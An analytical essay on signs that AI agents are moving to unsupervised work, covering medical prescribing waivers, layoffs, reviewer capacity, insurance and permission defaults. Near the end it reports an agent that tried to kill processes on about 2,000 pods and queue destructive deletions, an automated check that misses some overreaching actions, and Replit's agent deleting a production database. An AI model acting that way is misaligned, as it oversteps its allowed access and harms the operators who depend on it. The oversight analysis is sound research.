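Getting a waiver is harder than issuing a press release. Doctronic had to name the drugs, agree to monthly reporting and find officials willing to sign. The agreement is public, like a robotaxi permit, and shows which rules the state has stopped enforcing.

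A waiver that survives opposition is better evidence of a move to unsupervised operation than one that nobody noticed. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The board's head told Perrone that he and his colleagues had learned of it from the news. Officials refused to suspend it because, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), doctors were still checking every renewal. But the state later removed two drugs from the list and tightened its requirements for continuity of care. Nolla met the board before its own pilot began, and a doctor the board chose will oversee the reviews.

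A waiver can still be a poor guide to how people work:

- It may be narrow. Creams for acne are a small part of medicine, and about 40 states have passed laws on how far health providers may use AI, so Utah may be unusual.
- Politicians may want to attract companies. The state official in charge told Politico that the programme also aims to support entrepreneurs whose tools challenge existing rules, according to Becker's. Utah denies having any financial interest in the result.
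- The company may never use it fully. While doctors approved every renewal, Doctronic's waiver had removed nobody.
- The state can easily withdraw it. Either side can end Doctronic's agreement at any time and for any reason.

Stronger evidence would be an official record showing that a group of medicines had moved to the second stage and how many renewals were issued before a doctor saw them. Utah already requires Doctronic to report how many requests its AI accepts and how many of those a doctor reviews, so the state could publish this figure. A permanent change to the state's prescribing law would be stronger still, because lawmakers would have to repeal it to require a doctor's review again.

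### Work that never needed a licence

The opposing view is that waivers are a poor indicator because law lags behind practice. Unsupervised agents should spread fastest where no rule ever required a person, as in most software work, because companies there don't need permission. No general law requires an engineer to read a pull request before a company merges it, and paying a refund doesn't require a licence. A company can remove people from this work without leaving a legal record.

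This objection seems right about the total amount of unsupervised work, since a count of waivers would mostly reflect which professions require licences. But a waiver is useful evidence about the profession it covers. If pharmacies in Utah begin to fill thousands of prescription renewals that no doctor has seen, unsupervised work will have reached a field where the law previously required a doctor's decision and where mistakes can injure people.

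An observer who watched only for waivers in 2026 would have noticed Doctronic's pilot but missed Claude Code's new default.

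## Job cuts and the disappearance of reviewers

Job cuts are a poor guide to whether AI is supervised unless one knows what the people who left were doing. Outsiders often treat cuts as evidence that AI now works alone. A company that withdraws its reviewers may leave no legal record of the decision, but the change can still show up in its payroll.

Suppose the online shop employs 20 people to answer complaints and pay refunds. It buys an agent, dismisses 15 of them, and has the other five approve every refund the agent proposes. Despite the job cuts, the agent is fully supervised. A year later the shop moves the five reviewers to its sales team and lets the agent pay refunds by itself, so supervision ends without any further job cuts.

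Job cuts show that supervision is ending only if they remove people who directly check the agent's work and the agent keeps handling as much work as before. A business that lost half its customers would need fewer reviewers even if it supervised the agent just as closely.

### Support staff who came back

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, launched a customer-service chatbot in early 2024. According to *ИИ-бумеранг* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, the chatbot handled 2.3 million enquiries in its first month, about two thirds of the total, and Klarna claimed it did the work of 700 full-time employees. Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reports that Klarna's workforce fell from around 7,000 in 2022 to about 3,000, a drop that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, links to AI.

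The chatbot can't have caused departures before 2024, and Klarna had already frozen most hiring outside engineering in 2023. Siemiatkowski says about 20% of employees leave each year. A company of 7,000 that lost 20% a year and replaced nobody would have about 2,900 people after four years. Ordinary departures could account for nearly the whole fall in headcount, much as AT&T could reduce its number of telephone operators without dismissing them. AI may still be why Klarna could manage without replacing the people who left.

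Klarna began hiring human support staff again in 2025. Siemiatkowski said focusing too much on costs had lowered the quality of service, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*. But Klarna kept the chatbot for routine enquiries and gave people the complicated ones. The new staff do work the chatbot does badly rather than check its answers, so its routine answers may be no more supervised than before.

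Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision much faster. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because an AI bot would answer calls and deal with simple requests. Staff and their union objected that calls were rising. In August the bank admitted that its assessment had missed relevant facts, and offered the 45 people the choice of staying or leaving. Their job was to answer calls, not to review the bot's work, so the original cut wouldn't have shown that reviewers were disappearing either. But the case shows the value of checking an announcement against the volume of work, which the union could do because its members were taking the calls.

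Ford's case relates more closely to reviewers. In June 2026 the carmaker disclosed that it had hired or promoted 350 experienced engineers over three years, after its AI tools for quality control had proved disappointing. These engineers look for defects, including ones the tools miss. Vedomosti describes this as Ford taking back 350 people in 2026, but IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* notes that Ford hasn't said it dismissed them all because of AI.

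Some laid-off workers return to jobs that now include reviewing AI output. AzerNEWS's *Companies begin rehiring workers laid off due to AI*, which relays an Associated Press report, describes returning employees who want higher pay because they now also check the AI's answers and correct its mistakes. A company that rehires people for this purpose has increased its supervision of the AI, even if it employs fewer people than before.

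It's hard to tell how often this happens. The staffing firm Robert Half surveyed 2,000 US hiring managers, and 32% said their organisation had cut a role mainly because of AI or automation and later refilled it. Of those, 38% gave an unexpected need for human oversight or quality control as a reason, which is about 12% of all managers surveyed. Robert Half makes money by filling jobs. The figures also count an organisation that refilled one role out of 500 the same as one that refilled them all.

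### Block, with 4,000 fewer people

Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, announced in February 2026 that it would cut over 4,000 of its more than 10,000 jobs. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, attributed the cuts to AI tools combined with smaller teams. But he also admitted that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic, as Fox Business' *Jack Dorsey cuts nearly half of Block workforce amid major AI overhaul* reports.

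The Decoder's *Block cuts nearly half its workforce as Dorsey credits AI* argues that the causes of the cuts predated the AI tools. Block had capped its workforce at 12,000 in November 2023. A social media user cited in the article says the company had grown from 3,900 to 12,500 employees in the three years to December 2022. If those figures are right, Block still had about 50% more employees after the February cuts than before the pandemic.

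Block's output has held up since the job cuts. Dorsey claimed in August that the company was developing and releasing products faster (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). Third-quarter gross profit was up 22% from a year earlier, and the value of payments through Square was up 14%. This is good evidence that Block could do without many of the people it dismissed, but not that AI had replaced them, since an overstaffed company could have done the same without AI.

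The results also don't show whether Block's agents work unsupervised. Some of the 4,000 employees Block cut probably reviewed code or loans, but the total doesn't show how many. Gross profit is a poor measure of mistakes. *Block Quartalszahlen* (2026) reports rising loan losses, but Block's lending had grown by 40%, so losses would have risen even if its lending decisions were as good as before.

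Block's workforce had shrunk by more than 40%, but its spending on product development fell by only 11%, according to Observer's *Block CEO Jack Dorsey Takes A.I. Tools to Market* (2026). Block may have cut other departments more deeply, or it may have replaced salaries with spending on AI tools or contractors. Without a breakdown of the spending, outsiders can't tell whether contractors have taken over any of the checking. Observer also mentions a reported second round of layoffs in November.

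### The layoffs that employers attribute to AI

The most widely quoted count of AI layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps dismissed employees find new jobs. The firm counts the job cuts employers announce and records the reasons they give, but doesn't check whether the reasons are true or whether the cuts happen. CME Group (2026) warns that the count mixes cuts planned for the near future with later ones. For example, *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists Procter & Gamble's November plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

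Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026, or 21% of the total. The figure for the same months of 2025 was 54,694, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025). Subtracting the firm's running totals from each other shows how unevenly the 2026 cuts came:

| Period in 2026 | All announced cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | Share | AI cuts per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
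| January–April | 300,749 | 49,135 | 16% | 12,284 |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% | 38,579 |
| June–July | 79,278 | 24,999 | 32% | 12,500 |
| August–October | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% | 2,896 |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% | 20,992 |

A sudden rise or fall in monthly AI layoffs is weak evidence of how closely people supervise agents, because a few large employers can probably change the monthly figure a lot. Companies surely kept using agents between August and November. Claude Code's new default, which removed most permission prompts, took effect during the quietest months for AI layoffs.

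Total announced job cuts fell by 41% from 2025, but this is weak evidence for or against the idea that AI is replacing people. More than half of the fall came from government employers, whose cuts had been unusually high the year before.

Economists disagree about what other data show. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Elena Magrini of Lightcast, a labour market analysis company, said the data don't show AI replacing workers on a large scale. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026) cites Ed Yardeni, who sees some evidence of AI-related losses in official figures. Layoffs in professional and business services were 150,000 higher in March than a year earlier. Those figures don't record why people lost their jobs, and Magrini's statement doesn't rule out losses in particular occupations.

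Insurers are worth watching because they employ many people to check claims. They announced 5,711 job cuts in November, the most Challenger has recorded for the industry in one month, and the firm's Andy Challenger names insurers among the employers now citing AI. But Challenger sorts the cuts by industry, so its count doesn't show how many were claims checkers' jobs.

### Reasons to credit AI, and reasons to hide it

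Executives have an incentive to credit AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Block's shares rose 17% the morning after its announcement, and investors might have reacted less favorably if the company had said only that it had hired too many people. Fabian Stephany, a researcher quoted in Outlook Business' *AI Overtakes All Other Reasons For US Job Cuts As Layoffs Surge* (2026), suspects that companies use AI "to make good excuses".

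AI can also be the real reason for a layoff even when it doesn't take over the work, because a company may cut jobs to free up money for computing and AI research. According to CBS News, Andy Challenger said that the money for these jobs is going to AI whether or not AI replaces the people in them. If the company stops doing the work those people did, the layoffs are not evidence of how its agents operate.

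Other companies have reason not to disclose AI's role in layoffs. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that New York has required employers since 2025 to disclose on official layoff notices whether AI is a factor, and that no notice cited it in the following year. Either AI wasn't driving layoffs in New York or employers weren't reporting it accurately. An employment lawyer Giella interviewed blames unclear guidance on when AI counts as a factor.

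Employers may also adjust their explanation to the audience. A company that credits AI when speaking to investors hopes to look efficient, but the same statement on a state form could provoke a union or attract new regulation. New York senator Michelle Hinchey initially proposed taxing companies that replaced workers with AI, but later dropped the tax. An employer expecting such a tax would have had good reason to give the state a different explanation.

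Under SB 951, a California law signed in September 2026, an employer whose mass layoff results largely from AI will have to disclose the number of jobs affected, the type of technology and the functions it will automate. National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2027, while Giella gives July 2027.

If an insurer's layoff notice listed "checking claims that the AI has approved" among the functions being cut, outsiders would have direct evidence that the insurer was withdrawing supervision. But California's rule for mass layoffs applies only when at least 50 people at a site lose their jobs, so a company could dismiss five reviewers without filing a notice.

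A New York bill would go further by requiring employers to report each year on positions they leave unfilled because of AI, the tasks AI performs, and any human oversight. It would apply to businesses with more than 50 employees and to all publicly traded companies. The legislature passed it in June 2026, and in July it was awaiting the governor's signature, according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). If employers answered honestly, their reports would be much more useful than layoff counts.

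### Reviewers, agents and the time between them

Even an accurate count of reviewers needs a denominator. If $R$ reviewers can each check $k$ actions a day and the agent takes $V$ actions, the largest share they can check is

$$c = \frac{Rk}{V},$$

up to a maximum of 100%. At one minute per refund, a reviewer can check 480 in an eight-hour day, so five reviewers can check 2,400. If the agent pays 2,400 refunds a day, they can read every one. If it pays 24,000, they can read only 10%, although the shop still employs all five.

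A company can therefore withdraw most of its supervision without cutting reviewers if the amount of work to review grows. Anthropic, for example, merged about 12 times as many changes a day into its main code repository in September as in May. If the same people had spent the same hours on review, the time available for each change would have fallen by over 90%. Conversely, a shop that reviews refunds could employ half as many reviewers without checking any less if a better screen halved the time each refund took.

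The number of agents per supervisor is harder to interpret for software than for robotaxis, because it's less clear what counts as one agent. Cruise disclosed how many cars it had per remote assistant, and cars are easy to count. But a shop with five reviewers could handle the same complaints with one program that holds 1,000 conversations at once or with 1,000 copies that hold one each. Its ratio would be 0.2 agents per supervisor with the single program and 200 with the copies. Minutes of human review per 100 actions would be a better measure, because splitting an agent into copies wouldn't change it.

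Unlike announcements of future cuts, payroll records count actual employees. But many people review as only part of their job, and payroll records don't show when they stop. An engineer who no longer reads pull requests keeps her title and salary. Software testers and insurers' claims checkers are easier to track because checking is most of their job, though testers also check code that people wrote. Content moderators mostly check users' posts, so a fall in their number might mean that AI had taken over moderation, rather than that people had stopped checking an agent's work.

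People can also stop doing a task but stay at the company. Ingka, which runs most of the world's Ikea shops, introduced a chatbot that handles about 47% of customer enquiries. The company then retrained many of its support staff as interior design advisers instead of cutting around 8,500 jobs. A researcher who looked only for layoffs would have missed how much of their old work these people had stopped doing.

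### A version that would be hard to fake

A much stronger sign would be a company going a year without anyone, including contractors and employees in other jobs, reviewing its agent's actions case by case, while the agent handled at least as much of the same work with no more errors.

A year is long enough for early regrets to show. Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision within about a month, but Klarna didn't do so until the year after it launched its chatbot. A year also includes the shop's busiest season, when managers would be most tempted to bring people back. The work has to stay the same because otherwise the agent could keep its error rate down by passing every difficult complaint to an employee.

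Errors are the hardest part to measure. If the reviewers were the ones who recorded mistakes, recorded mistakes will fall to zero when they leave. An auditor should instead check random samples from before and after the change, using the same standard for both. If the true error rate doubled from 1% to 2%, samples of 300 would contain about three errors before and six after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Samples of 3,000 would contain about 30 and 60, a difference that is probably not due to chance. Checking each of the larger samples would take about 50 hours at a minute per refund.

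The auditor would also need the contractors' invoices and the agent vendor's staffing records, to rule out hidden workers like those who entered Presto's orders. The auditor should also ask employees in neighbouring departments whether they now correct the agent's mistakes, since a company can cut its reviewers and shift their work to its accountants.

Faking all this would be expensive for a large operation. A shop that paid 24,000 refunds a day would have to hide about 50 full-time reviewers from the auditor for a year. A shop that paid 200 a day could do it with one discreet employee, so this sign is more convincing for companies whose agents do a lot of work.

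## Which signs come first, and where they conflict

A year without reviewers is strong evidence that a company's agents run unsupervised, but anyone who waits for that evidence will learn of the change a year late. Economists have the same problem with recessions, so they look for statistics that change direction before the rest of the economy does.

### How an indicator earns its place

A leading indicator usually turns before the economy does, a coincident indicator at about the same time, and a lagging indicator afterwards. In *Indicators of Business Expansions and Contractions*, Moore and Shiskin (1967) classed the average working week in manufacturing as leading, industrial production as roughly coincident and long-term unemployment as lagging. This order makes sense because a factory can cut overtime within days, but a dismissed worker counts as long-term unemployed only after 15 weeks.

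Economists also want a leading indicator to have a track record. In 1938 Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns went through nearly 500 statistics and kept 71. *Criteria for Selecting Indicators* (Moore, 1950) explains that their main test required a leading indicator of recoveries to have turned before the economy did in at least two thirds of the recoveries it covered. Moore objected that this treated short and long records alike. He assumed that a statistic had a 43% chance of leading at any one turning point by luck. It would then lead at four or more of six peaks about 22% of the time, but at 14 or more of 21 only 2.5% of the time.

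A leading indicator with a long record can still give false alarms. The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* (2022) predicted a US recession starting around the end of that year or early in 2023. Yardeni QuickTakes' *Leading Indicator Still Misleading* (2024) reported that by January 2024 the Conference Board's leading index had fallen for 23 months in a row, while its coincident index was at a record high. The Conference Board then withdrew the forecast.

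AI agents have no such record, because there has been only one transition and it isn't finished. On Moore's assumption, a worthless sign would have a 43% chance of appearing early in a single transition, but only about a 3% chance of appearing early in all four of software, customer support, medicine and finance. That calculation treats the four fields as independent, but agents in all of them run on the same few companies' models.

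### The signposts in December 2026

This table numbers the signs in a plausible order of appearance within one field of work. An instance is "firm" if the company involved or a public document establishes it.

| Signpost | First firm instance | Field | How hard to fake | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Users bypass prompts | February 2026: experienced Claude Code users, in over 40% of sessions | Software | Easy for the vendor, which holds the logs | A quarter of all interactive sessions started that way by June |
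| 2. Defaults change | August 2026: Claude Code | Software | Hard to fake, easy to reverse | Now covers Enterprise customers; some scripted runs have gone back |
| 3. Low-risk write access | By November 2026: Anthropic's lowest-risk changes to Claude Code | Software | Hard in public repositories, easier in private ones | Optional in at least three products; share of changes unknown |
| 4. Prices tied to results | 2023: Fin | Customer support | The price is hard to fake, but a person may still do part of the work | At least five vendors offer them |
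| 5. Insurance without a review condition | None confirmed from a contract | None yet | Hard, if outsiders can read the contract | Several insurers cover agents; their terms on review are mostly unknown |
| 6. Legal waivers | October 2025: Doctronic in Utah | Medicine | Very hard | No public evidence of renewals sent out before a doctor saw them |
| 7. Loss of reviewers | None confirmed | None yet | Hard for large operations | Many cuts credited to AI, but few details of who checked agents |
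| No fixed place: people intervene less | August–December 2025: Anthropic's staff | Software | Easy | Cause still unclear |

### Why the signs might come in this order

Each step needs the agreement of more people, or of people with more to lose. A developer can bypass permission prompts alone. A vendor that changes a default has to defend it to all its customers, and a company that lets an agent merge code has to accept the consequences. Prices tied to results need a contract between the vendor and the company. An insurer then has to risk its own money on another company's agent, and officials have to sign a waiver. Companies would cut reviewers last because they can restore a permission prompt in minutes but may need months to rehire and retrain people.

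Some evidence suggests that the early steps cause one another. Anthropic says Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. An agent that doesn't stop for approval can also produce more code for people to review. Anthropic says that at Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, the people using it complete about 25% more pull requests. This may be because the most productive engineers switched first, but either way, more pull requests would make an automatic approver more attractive.

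The later steps are mostly conjecture. Only the first three have happened in the proposed order, all in software and mainly at one company. Three events can happen in six orders, so chance alone would produce this one a sixth of the time.

### Cases that break the order

Across fields, the dates hardly follow the order. Intercom charged by result three years before Claude Code changed its default, and Utah signed Doctronic's waiver ten months before that change. Replit's agent was able to delete a production database in July 2025, although probably nobody had decided to give it that power.

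The order therefore applies only within a single field, and only to access that a company grants deliberately. Those are large exceptions, and adding another for every case that doesn't fit would make the claim impossible to disprove. The order would be wrong for software if insurers commonly covered unreviewed actions, or companies dismissed their code reviewers, before most companies let agents merge even low-risk changes.

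Insurance can be an early sign because insurers can write policies before any losses occur. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers often base AI policies on simulation tests of how likely the AI is to make errors. Such a policy is a possible leading indicator because the insurer has money at stake on its forecast, while a renewal after several years of claims would be a lagging indicator.

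Cowbell, a US insurer, plans to start selling a policy for small and medium-sized businesses with AI agents on 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, it will cover agents that "act without required approval". That wording may suit supervised agents better than unsupervised ones, because an agent can skip a required approval only if somebody still requires one. The policy therefore may not be a firm instance of the fifth signpost, which had none before it.

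Layoffs can also come too early, as Commonwealth Bank's did. Announced cuts are an early sign of what managers expect, but not necessarily of what agents will end up doing alone.

### Four kinds of work

In software, companies can take the first three steps quickly because engineers can undo most changes and no general law requires review. Without such a law, legal waivers may never appear.

In customer support, pricing was the first sign to appear, partly because a vendor can count resolved enquiries more easily than it can measure the value of a code change. A shop may keep requiring approval for refunds long after it has stopped reading the agent's answers to questions about opening hours.

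In medicine, if the law reserves a decision for a doctor, the legal waiver has to come first. Insurance may come at the same time, as in Utah's pilots. New defaults for coding agents may spread more slowly among health companies, because Anthropic's change doesn't apply to its HIPAA configuration.

Medical paperwork could move to unsupervised operation faster than treatment. Anthropic says an agent at Curative, a US health insurer, negotiates more than 2,000 contracts a week with health-care providers. At five minutes each, four or five full-time employees could read them all, so the volume alone doesn't rule out human review.

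Finance has the weakest evidence of the four because its source is a seller's opinion about what companies should do, which doesn't show what they actually do. In TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, an executive at Basware, which sells invoicing software, proposes that an agent first only recommend actions, then act within agreed limits while people review the exceptions, and finally work alone. Each business process would move through these stages separately, and move back if accuracy fell. An invoice agent might be allowed to read a supplier's record but not change the bank details, since one wrong account number could misdirect every later payment.

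If finance companies follow something like it, they will grant write access in stages, with payments and bank details last. They may hold back because they can't easily recover money once it is sent. The law may not be the main obstacle, as the UK has already relaxed its rules on automated decisions.

### Defaults loosen while insurers exclude

Anthropic removed most permission prompts in the same year that US insurers began filing exclusions for generative AI. Anthropic seems to be saying that agents need less supervision, while the insurers seem to be saying that nobody should rely on them.

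The conflict is smaller than it looks. The standard exclusions are for general liability and don't take human review into account. Cyber insurance is more relevant to a coding agent, and Stewarts wrote in December that cyber policies didn't yet widely have exclusions broad enough to affect a victim of an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Vendors and insurers also have different incentives. A vendor earns more when customers use its agent more, and it usually doesn't have to pay for the damage, as an insurer does.

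A company may loosen its agent's settings faster than its insurance allows. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* warns that some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. A company that bought such a policy for an agent that drafts code might have no cover once it let the agent merge that code, or once the vendor replaced the model.

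The signs would conflict more sharply if an insurer refused to pay for decisions no person had approved, while its customers' agents by default no longer asked for approval. Some insurers have discussed a similar exclusion, but it isn't standard.

### Fewer interventions, and advice to keep reviewing

Anthropic's staff now intervene less often, but the company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. These facts are consistent if people have stopped intervening in routine work but still check dangerous changes. Breaking down intervention rates by how much harm an action could do would show whether this is true. If the rate has fallen just as far for production changes, users are probably ignoring the advice.

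The advice is weak evidence that people are needed. A cautious vendor would give it even if its agent were excellent, because it is easy to give and may protect the vendor if something goes wrong.

An incident inside Anthropic is a better reason to keep reviewing. The company says its agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. The automated check stopped it. But in Anthropic's March test, the check missed 17% of such overreaching actions. At that rate, about one gets through for every five it stops.

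### Careful spread or adoption ahead of the evidence

These signs may mean that autonomy is spreading outwards from low-stakes work. Claude Code's check is stricter about actions that are hard to undo, Anthropic requires two people for its riskiest changes, and Utah began with renewals of medicines that patients already took. If so, companies are removing people where mistakes do little harm and will go further as results come in.

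The signs could instead mean that adoption is outpacing the evidence. Before Anthropic published its comparison of people with the automated check, a quarter of Claude Code sessions already had no prompts. Insurers are selling policies without a record of past losses, and most of the favourable results come from companies that sell agents.

The first interpretation fits the official rules better, and the second fits what users do. Both could be true of the same company if its policy file requires a person to approve payment code and that person approves it without reading it.

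Companies' responses to worsening results would help decide between them. The Basware executive says that almost every deployment plan he sees describes how an agent's authority will grow, and very few describe how it will shrink, though this is one person's impression. If an agent's error rate doubled and its access stayed the same, it would be hard to argue that the company was basing the agent's authority on evidence.

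### What forecasters watch

Two groups of forecasters with very different expectations have said which evidence they take seriously. *AI as Normal Technology*, by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will spread gradually, like earlier technologies. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in the same month, predicts that progress will accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research.

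In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan matches a different measure to each stage of a technology's spread: benchmarks for new methods, "uplift" studies of how much a product helps its users, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators once people have adapted to it. These measures run roughly from leading to lagging indicators. Bypassed prompts and new defaults belong to early adoption, and the loss of reviewers would come later, as people adapt.

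The groups disagree most about the first stage. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team treats some benchmarks, such as RE-Bench for AI research engineering, as important evidence of how close AI research is to automation. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an agent can beat people on a benchmark without being able to do their jobs.

Both groups agreed in that November 2025 essay that AI might still be unusable by 2029 in "high-assurance settings", where failures are unacceptable. They also agreed that current AIs shouldn't control critical systems autonomously. The use of AI in high-assurance settings would be a good late sign, but no single event could refute the groups' prediction because they said only "might". They were still working on metrics that could distinguish between the two futures they expected.

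Another of their shared predictions was that AI wouldn't be able to operate autonomously for long periods until it could do virtually everything people can. There is already some evidence against it. According to Anthropic, Nuro now runs research agents overnight, though engineers review the resulting pull requests in the morning.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since worked on tests that come closer to measuring the need for supervision. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* recommends testing agents on long, messy real-world tasks, which often need a person to intervene, and reading the agents' logs closely. Such tests use small samples, so they are better at showing why an agent needs help than how often it does.

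They also helped write a proposal to measure reliability separately from accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). The difference matters for deciding when people can stop supervising an agent. Suppose two refund agents are each right 95% of the time. If one always fails on orders in foreign currencies, a shop can send those orders to an employee and let the agent handle the rest alone. If the other fails unpredictably, an employee would have to check every refund to catch the same mistakes.
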